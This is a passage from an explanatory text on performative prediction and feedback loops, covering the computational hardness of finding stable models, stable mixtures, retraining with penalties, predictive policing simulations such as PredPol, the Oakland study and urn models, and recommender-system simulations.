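When ρ is above 1, retraining may diverge even though a stable model exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding such a model is then PPAD-hard, so no algorithm is likely to do it efficiently in every case.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although finding it may take impractically long. A typical problem gives one end of a path in a vast network of paths without forks and asks for another end. Another end must exist, but the path may be too long to follow in a reasonable time. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Nobody has found an efficient general algorithm for finding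 Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness even for squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model. With a permitted error of 0.001 on their measure, the hard cases include some with ρ no greater than about 1.07, and this figure gets closer to 1 as the permitted error shrinks. An efficient algorithm exists if ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller amount relative to the permitted error.

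They also prove a limit that does not depend on any assumption about PPAD. An algorithm that learns about the population only by retraining and observing the result may need a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This hardly matters for a model with one parameter, but it rules out a practical general method of this kind for large models.

These are worst-case results, and many loops with strong feedback are easy to solve. But a problem can be hard even when the response is linear. A stable model would normally come from solving a set of linear equations, but in the hard problems each parameter has an upper and a lower limit, and the algorithm has to work out which parameters end up at a limit.

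### Stable mixtures

Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo avoid this difficulty in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the learner choose at random among several models. In a school district, each student would receive a prediction from a randomly drawn model and respond to that prediction. The random choice is a stable mixture if no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on the pooled data. As in retraining, this comparison treats the data as fixed.

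Their proof uses online learning, in which an algorithm updates its model as each new case arrives. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that does best on the same cases. Some standard algorithms bring the average regret per case towards zero even if an adversary chooses each case after seeing the current model. People who react to a model cannot make the algorithm's task harder than such an adversary could, so the guarantee holds for any distribution map.

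After many rounds, the learner can draw one of its past models at random. The stability gap of this mixture is how much the best single model would beat it by on the pooled data, and on average the gap is at most the average regret. If the learner fits each new model to all the data gathered so far and the loss is strongly convex, the gap after T rounds is roughly proportional to (log T)/T. If the loss is convex but has no curvature, gradient descent achieves a gap proportional to 1/√T.

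The bridge example illustrates this kind of stability. Drivers jam the bridge if the forecast is below 1/2 and avoid it otherwise. Suppose the traffic service forecasts 0.5 on half the days and 0.49 on the others. The bridge is clear on the days with the 0.5 forecast and jammed on the rest, so the average loss is (0.5² + 0.51²)/2, or about 0.255. The best single forecast on the pooled data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The gap is therefore about 0.005, and replacing 0.49 with 0.499 reduces it to about 0.0005. The service can make the gap arbitrarily small, but not zero, by moving the lower forecast closer to 0.5.

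The bridge keeps switching between jammed and clear even though the mixture is almost stable. The same happens if the service refits its forecast to all past days. Starting from 0, it forecasts 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The forecasts approach 1/2, but the bridge eventually alternates every day. If the service forecast 1/2 every day, the bridge would always be clear, but the forecast would not be stable, because retraining would change it to 0. Stability here means that the learner has no reason to switch models, even if the environment keeps changing.

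The guarantee also assumes that the parameters have limits, and a runaway loop that hits a limit can count as stable. In an earlier example, the outcome was 1 + 2θ and retraining gave 1, 3, 7 and 15. If θ cannot exceed 10, retraining stops at 10. The outcome is then 21, and 10 is the closest permitted forecast, so the model is stable although its forecast is wrong by 11. Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback. The result shows that the learner's regret stays under control, but the outcome may still have gone as far as the limits allow.

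Finding a stable mixture by online learning can take a very large number of deployments. With gradient descent on a merely convex loss, shrinking the guaranteed gap tenfold takes a hundred times as many. Farina and Perdomo give a method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026) that needs about d log(1/accuracy) deployments for a model with d parameters, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Shrinking the gap tenfold then adds only a number of deployments proportional to d. They argue that deployments are often the bottleneck, since a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

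The method repeatedly narrows down the range of possible parameters:

1. It picks a model from inside the remaining range, and engineers deploy it and collect data.
2. It uses those data to calculate the gradient of the loss.
3. It discards the part of the range that lies in the direction of rising loss and repeats the process on what remains.
4. When the remaining range is small enough, it calculates how often to use each of the deployed models. This step needs no further deployments.

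The discarded region may contain stable models, because each gradient comes from the data of one particular model. The method still works because it looks for a mixture of models rather than a single stable one. It collects enough models that, for any alternative, at least one collected model does about as well as the alternative on the collected model's own data. The final step then finds weights for which the mixture as a whole does about as well as any alternative. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can use substantially fewer deployments in the worst case when the required accuracy is finer than 1/d.

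If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting mixture gives a single stable model. Averaging fails for the bridge, where no finite ρ exists. The average of the forecasts 0.5 and 0.49 is 0.495, and issuing that forecast leads to a jam every day, so retraining would change the forecast to 1.

Both papers require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4. The guarantees therefore do not extend to neural networks in general. A stable mixture may also perform badly, because a single stable model counts as a mixture and can have the highest performative risk of any model.

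### Stable signals under strong feedback

Random mixtures require almost no assumptions about the population, but they are little help in predicting the path of a particular loop. Hardt can calculate a loop's path because he assumes that the response equals a baseline plus a multiple of the prediction. In his example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video. The baseline, which he calls the stable signal, reflects the video's quality. The prediction adds to the watch time because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

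For one video, let s be the signal, b the feedback coefficient and f the current prediction. The average watch time is s + bf. Engineers choose the next prediction, g, to minimise the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the square of the prediction:

(g − s − bf)² + λg²

The slope of this expression is zero when g − s − bf + λg = 0, which gives the update

g = (s + bf)/(1 + λ)

Repeating the update leads to a fixed point at s/(1 + λ − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b/(1 + λ). With a positive b, retraining converges if λ is greater than b − 1. Suppose the signal is 1, b is 3 and the first prediction is 0:

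| Round | Prediction without penalty | Prediction with λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.242 |

Without a penalty, each step is three times as large as the last. With a penalty of 6, the error shrinks to 3/7 of its size in each round and the prediction approaches 0.25. In this simple case, as in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, the penalty works by adding curvature to the loss, which lowers ρ from 3 to 3/7. Hardt adds a formula for the limit and shows that it does not change if deployment alters how often different kinds of video appear.

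Every prediction converges to a quarter of the signal, so a video of quality 2 ends up with a prediction of 0.5 and ranks above a video of quality 1, which ends up with 0.25. The predictions are far too low. At a prediction of 0.25, visitors watch for 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 units of time, seven times as long as predicted. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not their absolute values.

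Without a penalty, the performatively stable prediction is s/(1 − b), or −0.5 for the video of quality 1 and −1 for the video of quality 2. These predictions rank the better video lower and give negative watch times. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding a penalty to force convergence can remove the meaningful equilibria. In this example, the penalty replaces a stable point that would be useless for ranking, but a lender who needs accurate probabilities could not use the penalised predictions without adjusting them.

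If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the direction of the predictions, meaning their sizes relative to each other, converges to the signal's direction for any positive b, unless the initial predictions point in exactly the opposite direction. In his illustration, a click depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, so his bound on the error is multiplied by 0.9 each round. If the initial predictions are unrelated to quality, at an angle of 90 degrees to the signal, the angle is at most 14 degrees after 20 rounds.

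### Calculating the stable point from two retrainings

Engineers can calculate the feedback from the ratio of two successive changes in the prediction, as in the lender example. With a penalty, they also have to multiply the ratio by 1 + λ, which is 7 here. In the table, the first two penalised steps are 0.143 and 0.061. Their ratio is 3/7, so b = 3. The update formula then gives a signal of 1, and the unpenalised stable point is 1/(1 − 3), or −0.5.

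This works even if retraining diverges. It also saves time when retraining converges, because the bank could calculate its stable value of 10% after two rounds. But even a small outside change distorts the answer. If a weaker economy raised the bank's third forecast from 9.36% to 9.6%, the bank would estimate b as 0.5 instead of 0.4 and put the stable value at 10.8%.

### Where the stable-signal result can fail

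Hardt's formula requires the average outcome to change in proportion to the prediction. He extends it to some curved responses, including probabilities whose log-odds change in proportion to the model's score, but engineers then have to use a loss function that matches the curve. The theory doesn't cover thresholds such as the one at the bridge. When feedback is strong, the response also can't stay proportional indefinitely, because watch times can't be negative and default rates can't exceed 100%.

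The ranking result also assumes that feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt's formulas for unequal feedback show how the ranking can go wrong. With a penalty of 6, a video of quality 1 and feedback of 3 receives a prediction of 0.25, while a video of quality 1.2 that gains nothing from promotion receives about 0.17. The worse video ranks first because promotion has a larger effect on it.

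If there is no signal, meaning s is 0 for every video, retraining with a sufficiently large penalty drives all predictions to 0, while retraining with rescaling keeps the initial ranking forever. Even a strong signal need not measure quality. The mathematics requires only that the signal doesn't depend on the model, so it could be a prejudice that viewers had before the platform existed.

Finally, the result requires that every kind of case keep appearing in the data, though its frequency may change. Hardt calls this unchanged support. The result therefore does not cover the most severe form of selective observation, such as when a bank stops lending to a whole group of applicants.

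Hardt allows the signal and the feedback to vary over time. If b stays below 1 + λ by a fixed margin and is not too strongly negative, the initial model's influence dies out. The predictions may then follow a moving signal instead of settling on one value.

### Several learners

When several organisations retrain on the same population, each one's model becomes part of the others' environment. Suppose two lenders serve the same borrowers, and each percentage point that either lender predicts adds 0.4 points to the default rate. If both start at 6% and retrain together, their forecasts rise to 10.8%, then 14.64%, and approach 30%. Either lender alone would settle at 10%. With three lenders, the forecasts rise to 13.2%, then 21.84%, and keep rising until they reach 100%.

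A lender that estimated its own feedback from two retrainings would also get the wrong answer. With two lenders, the second step is 0.8 times the first, so each lender would estimate its feedback as 0.8, although its own model contributes only 0.4 and the other lender's model contributes the rest.

Narang and colleagues proved in 2023 that retraining by several learners converges if a combined ratio is below 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes this ratio as the square root of the sum of the squares of the learners' individual ρ values, where each ρ depends on how that learner's data respond to all the models together. In the lending example, the combined ratio is 0.4 times the number of lenders, so it is 0.8 for two and 1.2 for three. Retraining in that example does start to diverge when the ratio passes 1.

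Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to several learners without any such limit. If every learner uses an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero, then over a long run none of them could have done noticeably better on the data that appeared by using a single fixed model. The learners don't have to coordinate. But to use the result later as a random mixture, they must all draw their models from the same past round, because the guarantee doesn't cover learners who draw independently.

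The guarantee can also hold when the outcome is very bad. Once all three lenders forecast a 100% chance of default, every borrower defaults and every forecast is correct, so no lender could reduce its prediction error by switching to another model.

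## Models and simulations of predictive policing

The lenders in these examples could count their defaults, but police forces know only about the crimes that residents report or officers come across. Predictive policing software uses these records to forecast where crime will happen. Police then send patrols to those places and so observe more of the crime there than elsewhere (selective observation). Researchers have used mathematical models and simulations to work out when this distorts the records and by how much.

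### PredPol's aftershock formula

The best-known software of this kind came from PredPol, a Californian company founded in 2012 and later renamed Geolitica. Its developers adapted a method that seismologists use to forecast aftershocks. A burglary, like an earthquake, may raise the chance of another one nearby for a while, for instance because burglars return to streets where they have succeeded. The software divides a city into small boxes and calculates a crime rate for each:

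rate at time t = μ + Σ kω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over past crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime immediately raises the rate by kω, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω, adding k expected crimes in total. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) gives the same formula with θ in place of k.

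Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, k is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. If one crime has just happened there and another happened a week ago, the first adds 0.03 and the second adds 0.015, so the forecast is 0.095 crimes a day, nearly twice the background rate. In a trial in Los Angeles, officers received a daily map of 20 boxes in their division, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time to spare.

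The formula does not use residents' race or income. PredPol (2019) stated that it collected only the type, place, time and case number of each incident. But Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that such a formula predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may differ from where crime happens. If extra patrols lead to extra records in a box, the box's forecast rises, because the new records add to the sum and also raise μ, which the software estimates from the same data.

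### The Oakland simulation

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To judge its forecasts, they needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police. As Isaac (2018) explains in *Human in the Loop*, they took a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents based on census data, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many of these residents used illegal drugs. They then mapped the estimated users onto squares of 150 by 150 metres.

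The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, so the number of users in a square depended mainly on how many people lived there. The police records were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents had low incomes and were not white. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records, the squares it selected for patrols closely matched the areas in the records and left out most of the other areas where the survey estimates placed drug users. These patrols would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

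This result shows bias without feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. Lum and Isaac introduced feedback in another run by giving each targeted square a 20% chance of yielding additional crimes that day. The algorithm's predicted odds of crime in the targeted squares, compared with the rest of the city, then rose well above those in the original run.

Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home. HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum and Isaac did the work, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. This is only a partial answer, since the indoor places it mentions include parties and nightclubs, which may be far from the user's home. It adds, more convincingly, that the feedback result does not depend on the survey estimates.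 Extra discoveries raise the forecast for a square regardless of where drug use occurs, although the size of the effect depends on the assumed 20%.

### An urn model of patrols

Ensign and colleagues explain this feedback with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two areas, and the urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in the first area and a black ball for each crime on record in the second. Every day goes as follows:

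1. The officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the area with that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The chance of a discovery equals the area's true crime rate.

The first area's expected share of patrols therefore equals the share of red balls. Ensign and colleagues count the system as successful if each area's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

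If the two areas have equal crime rates, the correct share is 50%, but the urn's share does not tend toward that value. If the first area gets 70% of patrols, it also gets 70% of discoveries on average, so the records appear to confirm the 70%. Every share is stable, as with the self-fulfilling predictions of Miller and colleagues. Chance moves the share early on, but it settles as balls accumulate and each new one changes it less.

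The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely. With 12 red and 10 black, the average share is 54.5%, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, and the first area has a one-in-three chance of ending up with fewer patrols than the second. With hundreds of starting records, the share barely moves from its initial value, so the police would preserve an old imbalance between areas with equal crime.

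If the crime rates differ at all, the outcome no longer depends on the starting records. For example, if the rates are 10% and 11%, the first area has 47.6% of the crime. When both areas start with the same number of balls, the first area gets half of the patrols but only 47.6% of the discoveries, so its share of the balls falls and it gets fewer patrols. Once its share of the balls reaches 47.6%, it produces only 45.2% of new discoveries, so its share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to the second area.

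The proof concerns only the end state, which may take a very long time to reach. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the first area's share would, on the average path, take nearly 800 years of daily patrols to fall from a half to a third. A system that discards old records, as PredPol did, can shift much faster because each new record makes up more of the total.

### Adding residents' reports

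Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues therefore add balls for reports from both areas every day, and assume at first that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. Reports have weight w and discoveries have weight 1 − w. If the first area has crime rate p and receives a share x of patrols, the urn gains on average wp red balls from reports and (1 − w)px from discoveries. For the second area, which has the higher crime rate q, the gains are wq and (1 − w)q(1 − x).

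The urn settles when the share of red among the new balls equals the share already there. Solving for x gives

x = (1 + K)/2 − √( ((1 + K)/2)² − Kc )

where c is the first area's true share of crime, p/(p + q), and

K = w(p + q) / ((1 − w)(q − p))

K is large when reports have a high weight or the two areas have similar crime rates, and x is then close to c. These are the first area's shares of patrols, calculated from the paper's formula:

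| Weight of reports | Crime rates 10% and 11% | Crime rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reports only) | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 0 (discoveries only) | 0% | 0% |

The top row gives the correct shares. Reports prevent patrols from leaving the first area completely, but that area still receives too few patrols unless the police ignore discoveries. At a weight of one half, the error is about one percentage point when the rates are nearly equal and more than six points when one is double the other. Ensign and colleagues note that the error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is when forecasts are most useful to police.

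### Discarding some of the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of discovered incidents from areas that are patrolled more often. In their urn model, the colour of the first ball drawn determines which area the officer patrols. After a discovery, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one for the patrolled area only if the second ball has the other colour. Suppose two areas both have crime rates of 10%, and the first gets 90% of patrols. The first area then averages 0.09 discoveries a day and the second 0.01. The officer keeps a tenth of the discoveries from the first area and nine tenths of those from the second, which leaves 0.009 from each. Both areas therefore add records at the same average rate, and the patrol shares move towards 50%.

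Survey statisticians use a related method, Horvitz-Thompson weighting, when some people are more likely to be sampled than others. They divide each observation by its probability of being sampled. In the example, a discovery in the first area would count as 1/0.9, or 1.11, and one in the second as 1/0.1, or 10. The second weight is nine times the first, just as the proportion of discoveries the officer keeps is nine times higher in the second area. Discarding gives the same correction on average but wastes data, since the officer keeps only 18% of discoveries in this example. Neither method provides any information about an area that is never patrolled.

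Reported incidents do not need this thinning because they do not depend on patrols. When the data include both reported and discovered incidents, Ensign and colleagues thin only the discovered ones and count reports from the area without a patrol at full weight.

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model and its repair on the Oakland data from Lum and Isaac. The region with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, the next had 379, and a third region, chosen at random, had 7. They used these counts as the starting numbers of balls in the urn. For the true crime rates, they used survey-based estimates of daily drug use, which were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents, respectively. The first region thus had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. Its correct share of patrols was 56.7% when paired with the second region and 61.0%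 when paired with the random one.

Each simulation covered 1,000 days and ran 1,000 times, and every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. With discoveries alone, all patrols ended up in the busiest region in both pairings. With reports and discoveries weighted equally, the patrol shares were closer to the correct values but still wrong. The formula, which leaves out the disappearing balls, gives shares of 59.9% and 65.9% for this case. With the repair, the shares appeared to converge to the correct values.

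The researchers then replaced the urn with PredPol's own algorithm, trained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. They sent the officer to one of two regions at random, in proportion to the predicted rates, and simulated a year 300 times. Without thinning the discoveries, the shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct values, whereas every run of the urn model had moved towards the same extreme. When the researchers thinned the discoveries before feeding them to the algorithm, the shares fluctuated considerably, but around the correct values. This repair does not change the algorithm, so a police force could in principle apply it to software whose workings the vendor keeps secret.

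### Crimes that victims report

Brantingham and colleagues responded to both studies that most predictive policing systems use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and robbery, instead of arrests. They conceded that a feedback loop might still arise, but said that it would favour places where residents call the police. They disclosed that two of the paper's three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who was himself worried about the technology, raised a similar objection in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018). He wrote that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that Oakland did not use PredPol.

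Lum and Isaac responded in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that they had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered a comparison that is harder to find for other crimes. Isaac also cites emails that journalists uncovered, in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company predicted. The emails weaken the claim that PredPol never offered drug forecasts, but they do not show that any police force used such forecasts.

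The strength of the feedback loop depends heavily on the type of crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for around 80% of reported crimes and police at the scene for about 6%. If patrols supplied 6% of the records in the urn model with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the formula would give the first area 47.5% of patrols, almost exactly its true share. The developers' reply therefore largely answers the concern about a runaway loop for burglary, provided that reports track crime. Drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so patrols probably supply a much larger share of those records. The Oakland results, which concern drug offences, are therefore a poor guide to software that forecasts burglary.

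However, victims report crime at different rates in different areas. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied the consequences with a simulation of Bogotá in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. A survey of about 10,000 residents had asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

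A simulation of crime in Bogotá generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's population and rate of victimisation, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. An aftershock model similar to PredPol's learned from the remaining crimes. Each day, it selected the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime as hot spots. A model fitted to all the crimes chose about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model fitted to reported crimes chose 20.4% of the correct number in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported crimes, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% did. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy before the model selected it.

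Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for unreported crime by dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots about right in most districts, but the model often selected the wrong squares within them. Every square in a district received the same correction, even though by chance a larger share of crimes had gone unreported in some squares than in others. A simple moving average of past crimes had much the same problems as the aftershock model, so these came mainly from the data.

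This simulation has no feedback, and the bias stays constant over time. The urn model suggests that adding patrols would not remove it. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but 13% of victims report in one and 28% in the other. The first area's share of patrols then settles at 13/41, or 31.7%, according to the equation underlying the formula. This holds for any weight given to discoveries, as long as reports have some weight. Officers discover crimes in proportion to their patrols, so their discoveries repeat the imbalance that the reports created. Ensign and colleagues warn that their repair may fail if reports do not follow true crime rates.

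It is hard to predict which neighbourhoods will be disadvantaged by uneven crime reporting. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that residents who regard the police as legitimate are more willing to report crimes. Reporting may therefore be low in heavily policed minority areas, but Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults between Black people had the highest reporting rate of any group studied. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose records differ from those of similar areas, but cautions that this difference is not an estimate of the missing crime.

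Policing can also change how often people report crime, which would restore a feedback loop even in software that uses no data on crimes discovered by police. Isaac cites one study of large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household theft. Another study he cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. The first effect would draw more patrols to places that already have them, while the second would make crime in the affected neighbourhoods harder to detect.

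### Patrols that deter crime

The urn model also assumes that patrols have no effect on crime, although police send them to hot spots largely to prevent it. Deterrence makes a forecast partly self-negating, which works against the runaway loop. The model can be extended so that crime in each area falls in proportion to its share of patrols, by up to 20% if it receives all of them. With starting crime rates of 10% and 11% and no reports, patrols no longer abandon the first area. Its share settles at 28.6%, where the crime rate is 9.4% in both areas.

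If the maximum reduction is less than about 9%, crime in the second area stays higher even when every patrol goes there, and the loop runs away as before. Deterrence can therefore contain the feedback only if it is strong enough to outweigh the difference in crime rates. Field trials have produced conflicting estimates of its strength.

### A simulation with real crime records

In the urn model, the officer chooses an area at random, so both areas get some patrols for a long time. Police who visit only the top-ranked places can create a hot spot much faster. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Chapman and colleagues scattered simulated crimes evenly and at random, then sent simulated police to the ten areas that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest. Clear hot spots appeared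 after 48 days, but none formed without feedback.

Semsar and colleagues simulated predictive policing with crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two hot-spot maps, which estimate the density of past crimes. One map used data from the last month, and the other used a year or more of data. The simulated police force had 40 or 400 officers. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance between them. In half of the scenarios, the police also learned of crimes through reports, at a rate of 40% everywhere. The simulations included either all crimes or only aggravated assaults, which made eight scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times for 300 simulated days.

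On average, PredPol's algorithm led officers to the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios and produced the smallest gap in patrols between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But over time, patrols became less evenly spread in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with the one-month map, and in three with the longer one. An older and simpler method can thus produce the same kind of feedback, and the ranking of the methods after 300 days might not last.

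The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones when it used all crimes. This counts against the assumption that the loop always harms the same group, but it is weak evidence about actual bias in Baltimore. The simulation treats the police records as a complete list of crimes, so if they undercount crime in a neighbourhood, the simulation does too. It also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which excludes the bias that Akpinar and colleagues found, and it leaves out deterrence.

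Unlike the urn model, the Baltimore simulation did not always escalate. When reported crime moved to a different neighbourhood, patrols gradually followed, and the racial gap could narrow for a time before widening in the other direction. Semsar and colleagues stopped at 300 days because they could not have separated the effect of feedback from changes in crime itself over a longer period.

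## Simulations of recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or songs to show each user, and they learn from the clicks that follow. Their recommendations affect which clicks are recorded, because an item that nobody sees gets no clicks, however good it is. A highly ranked item gets more exposure and therefore more clicks, which raise its rank when engineers retrain the system.

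An invented example shows how this exposure loop can widen or shrink an early lead. Suppose a platform offers two items that users like equally, and one starts with 55% of the exposure and therefore gets 55% of the clicks. Each retraining then multiplies the log-odds of exposure (the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares) by a number k. If k is 1.5, the first item's share rises to 57.5%, 61.1% and 66.3% in three rounds and keeps rising towards 100%. If k is 0.5, the share falls to 52.5%, 51.3% and 50.6%. If k is 1, it stays at 55%, much as the urn model preserves an early lead between areas with equal crime.

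A platform's k might be above 1 if it puts the leading item in the top position and most users look no further, or below 1 if it deliberately shows less popular items more often than their clicks would justify. On a real platform, the strength of the loop also depends on what users want and how readily they follow recommendations. Simulations have to rely on assumptions about both, and much of the disagreement between them comes from differences in those assumptions.

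### Users whose tastes stay fixed

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a platform with 100 users. Ten new items arrive in each round, and every user picks one item they have not picked before. Users know on average 98% of the value they would get from an item, but they favour items near the top of the list. They divide an item's known value by its position raised to the power 0.8, then pick the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place must therefore look 6.3 times as valuable as the top item to be chosen over it.

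The researchers tested four common types of recommender. One ranks items by popularity, one matches their attributes to the user's interests, and one uses the choices of the user's friends. The fourth, matrix factorisation, uses hidden patterns in everyone's past choices. For comparison, they ran a random recommender and an ideal one that is given the true value of every item to every user.

To measure homogenisation, they paired each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two users have each chosen 50 items and share 20, the overlap is 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should share some choices anyway, so they measured how far the overlap exceeded its level under the ideal recommender.

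When each recommender was trained once, after 50 rounds, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level during the next 50 rounds and then returned to it. When the recommenders were retrained in every round after the first ten, all four pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing. Users did not get correspondingly more value from their choices. Users whose choices had become most like their neighbour's tended to get the least value relative to the ideal.

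Users' tastes never change in this simulation, so the extra overlap must come from changes in what they are shown. Its size depends on how strongly users favour the top of the list, although Chaney and colleagues report that their results held under other ways of modelling this preference. In their preliminary test, weighting the training data to account for the recommender's influence reduced homogenisation and increased the value users received.

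### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, started with the recorded purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. They simulated two years of further choices and retrained each of eight recommenders every month. In their model, the adoption rate is the chance that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently.

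The paradox in the title is that recommendations seem to make each person's choices more varied while concentrating everyone's choices on the same few items. Comparing adoption rates at the end of the two years partly reproduced this paradox. Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly, but the effect on individual Amazon customers was small.

Total purchases on Amazon, however, became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient of purchases is 0 if all items sell equally and approaches 1 if nearly all sales go to a few items. With a recommender called SpectralCF, it was 0.71 when customers ignored recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Raising the rate at which customers followed recommendations from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut those of electrical outlets by 86%. On Last.fm, total concentration changed much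 less.

Over time, however, individual choices became steadily less varied at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody takes a recommendation. The narrowing at that rate must come from the rule for independent choices. Under this rule, 40% of the items that a user considers are the user's own past favourites and another 40% are everyone's favourites, so habits can reinforce themselves without a recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the feedback loop narrows consumption and that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion.

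The simulation better supports the finding about total concentration on Amazon, because the effect there grew with the adoption rate. But the increase slowed over the two years, so concentration seemed to be approaching a limit.

### When users pass over what the system offers

The same recommender can promote or suppress extreme content, depending on how simulated users choose what to view. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) tries to explain conflicting evidence about YouTube. Bots that blindly followed recommendations reached increasingly extreme videos, but real viewers' browsing records suggested that most people reached such videos by other routes.

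The model has 600 users, ordered politically from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics. The far-left and far-right topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offers each user 20 videos, based on what the ten users with the most similar histories have watched.

The researchers first had users pick at random from these offers, like the bots. The share of extreme videos increased regardless of where users started. For users who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose modestly, from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps, compared with 12.5% of the catalogue.

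In the other simulation, users were more likely to pick the videos they valued more. They never watched more extreme content than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue according to their own tastes. On average they watched less of it, because few users valued such videos and the recommender had few clicks to learn from. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the effect does not depend on politics. A harmless niche topic such as Japanese carpentry could lose exposure in the same way.

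They tried only one set of parameters and offer the model as a possible explanation of the YouTube evidence. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared recommenders on films and other material with content warnings and found a similar result, though it did not involve retraining. In both of its data sets, a personalised recommender amplified content with warnings less than the other methods did.

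The result is compatible with the one by Chaney and colleagues, although the two sound like opposites. A recommender that gives niche items little exposure suppresses extreme videos and also serves people with unusual tastes badly. Whether low exposure is a benefit depends on the items. Low exposure also does not remove the demand, since users who want a niche video can still find it through subscriptions or other websites.

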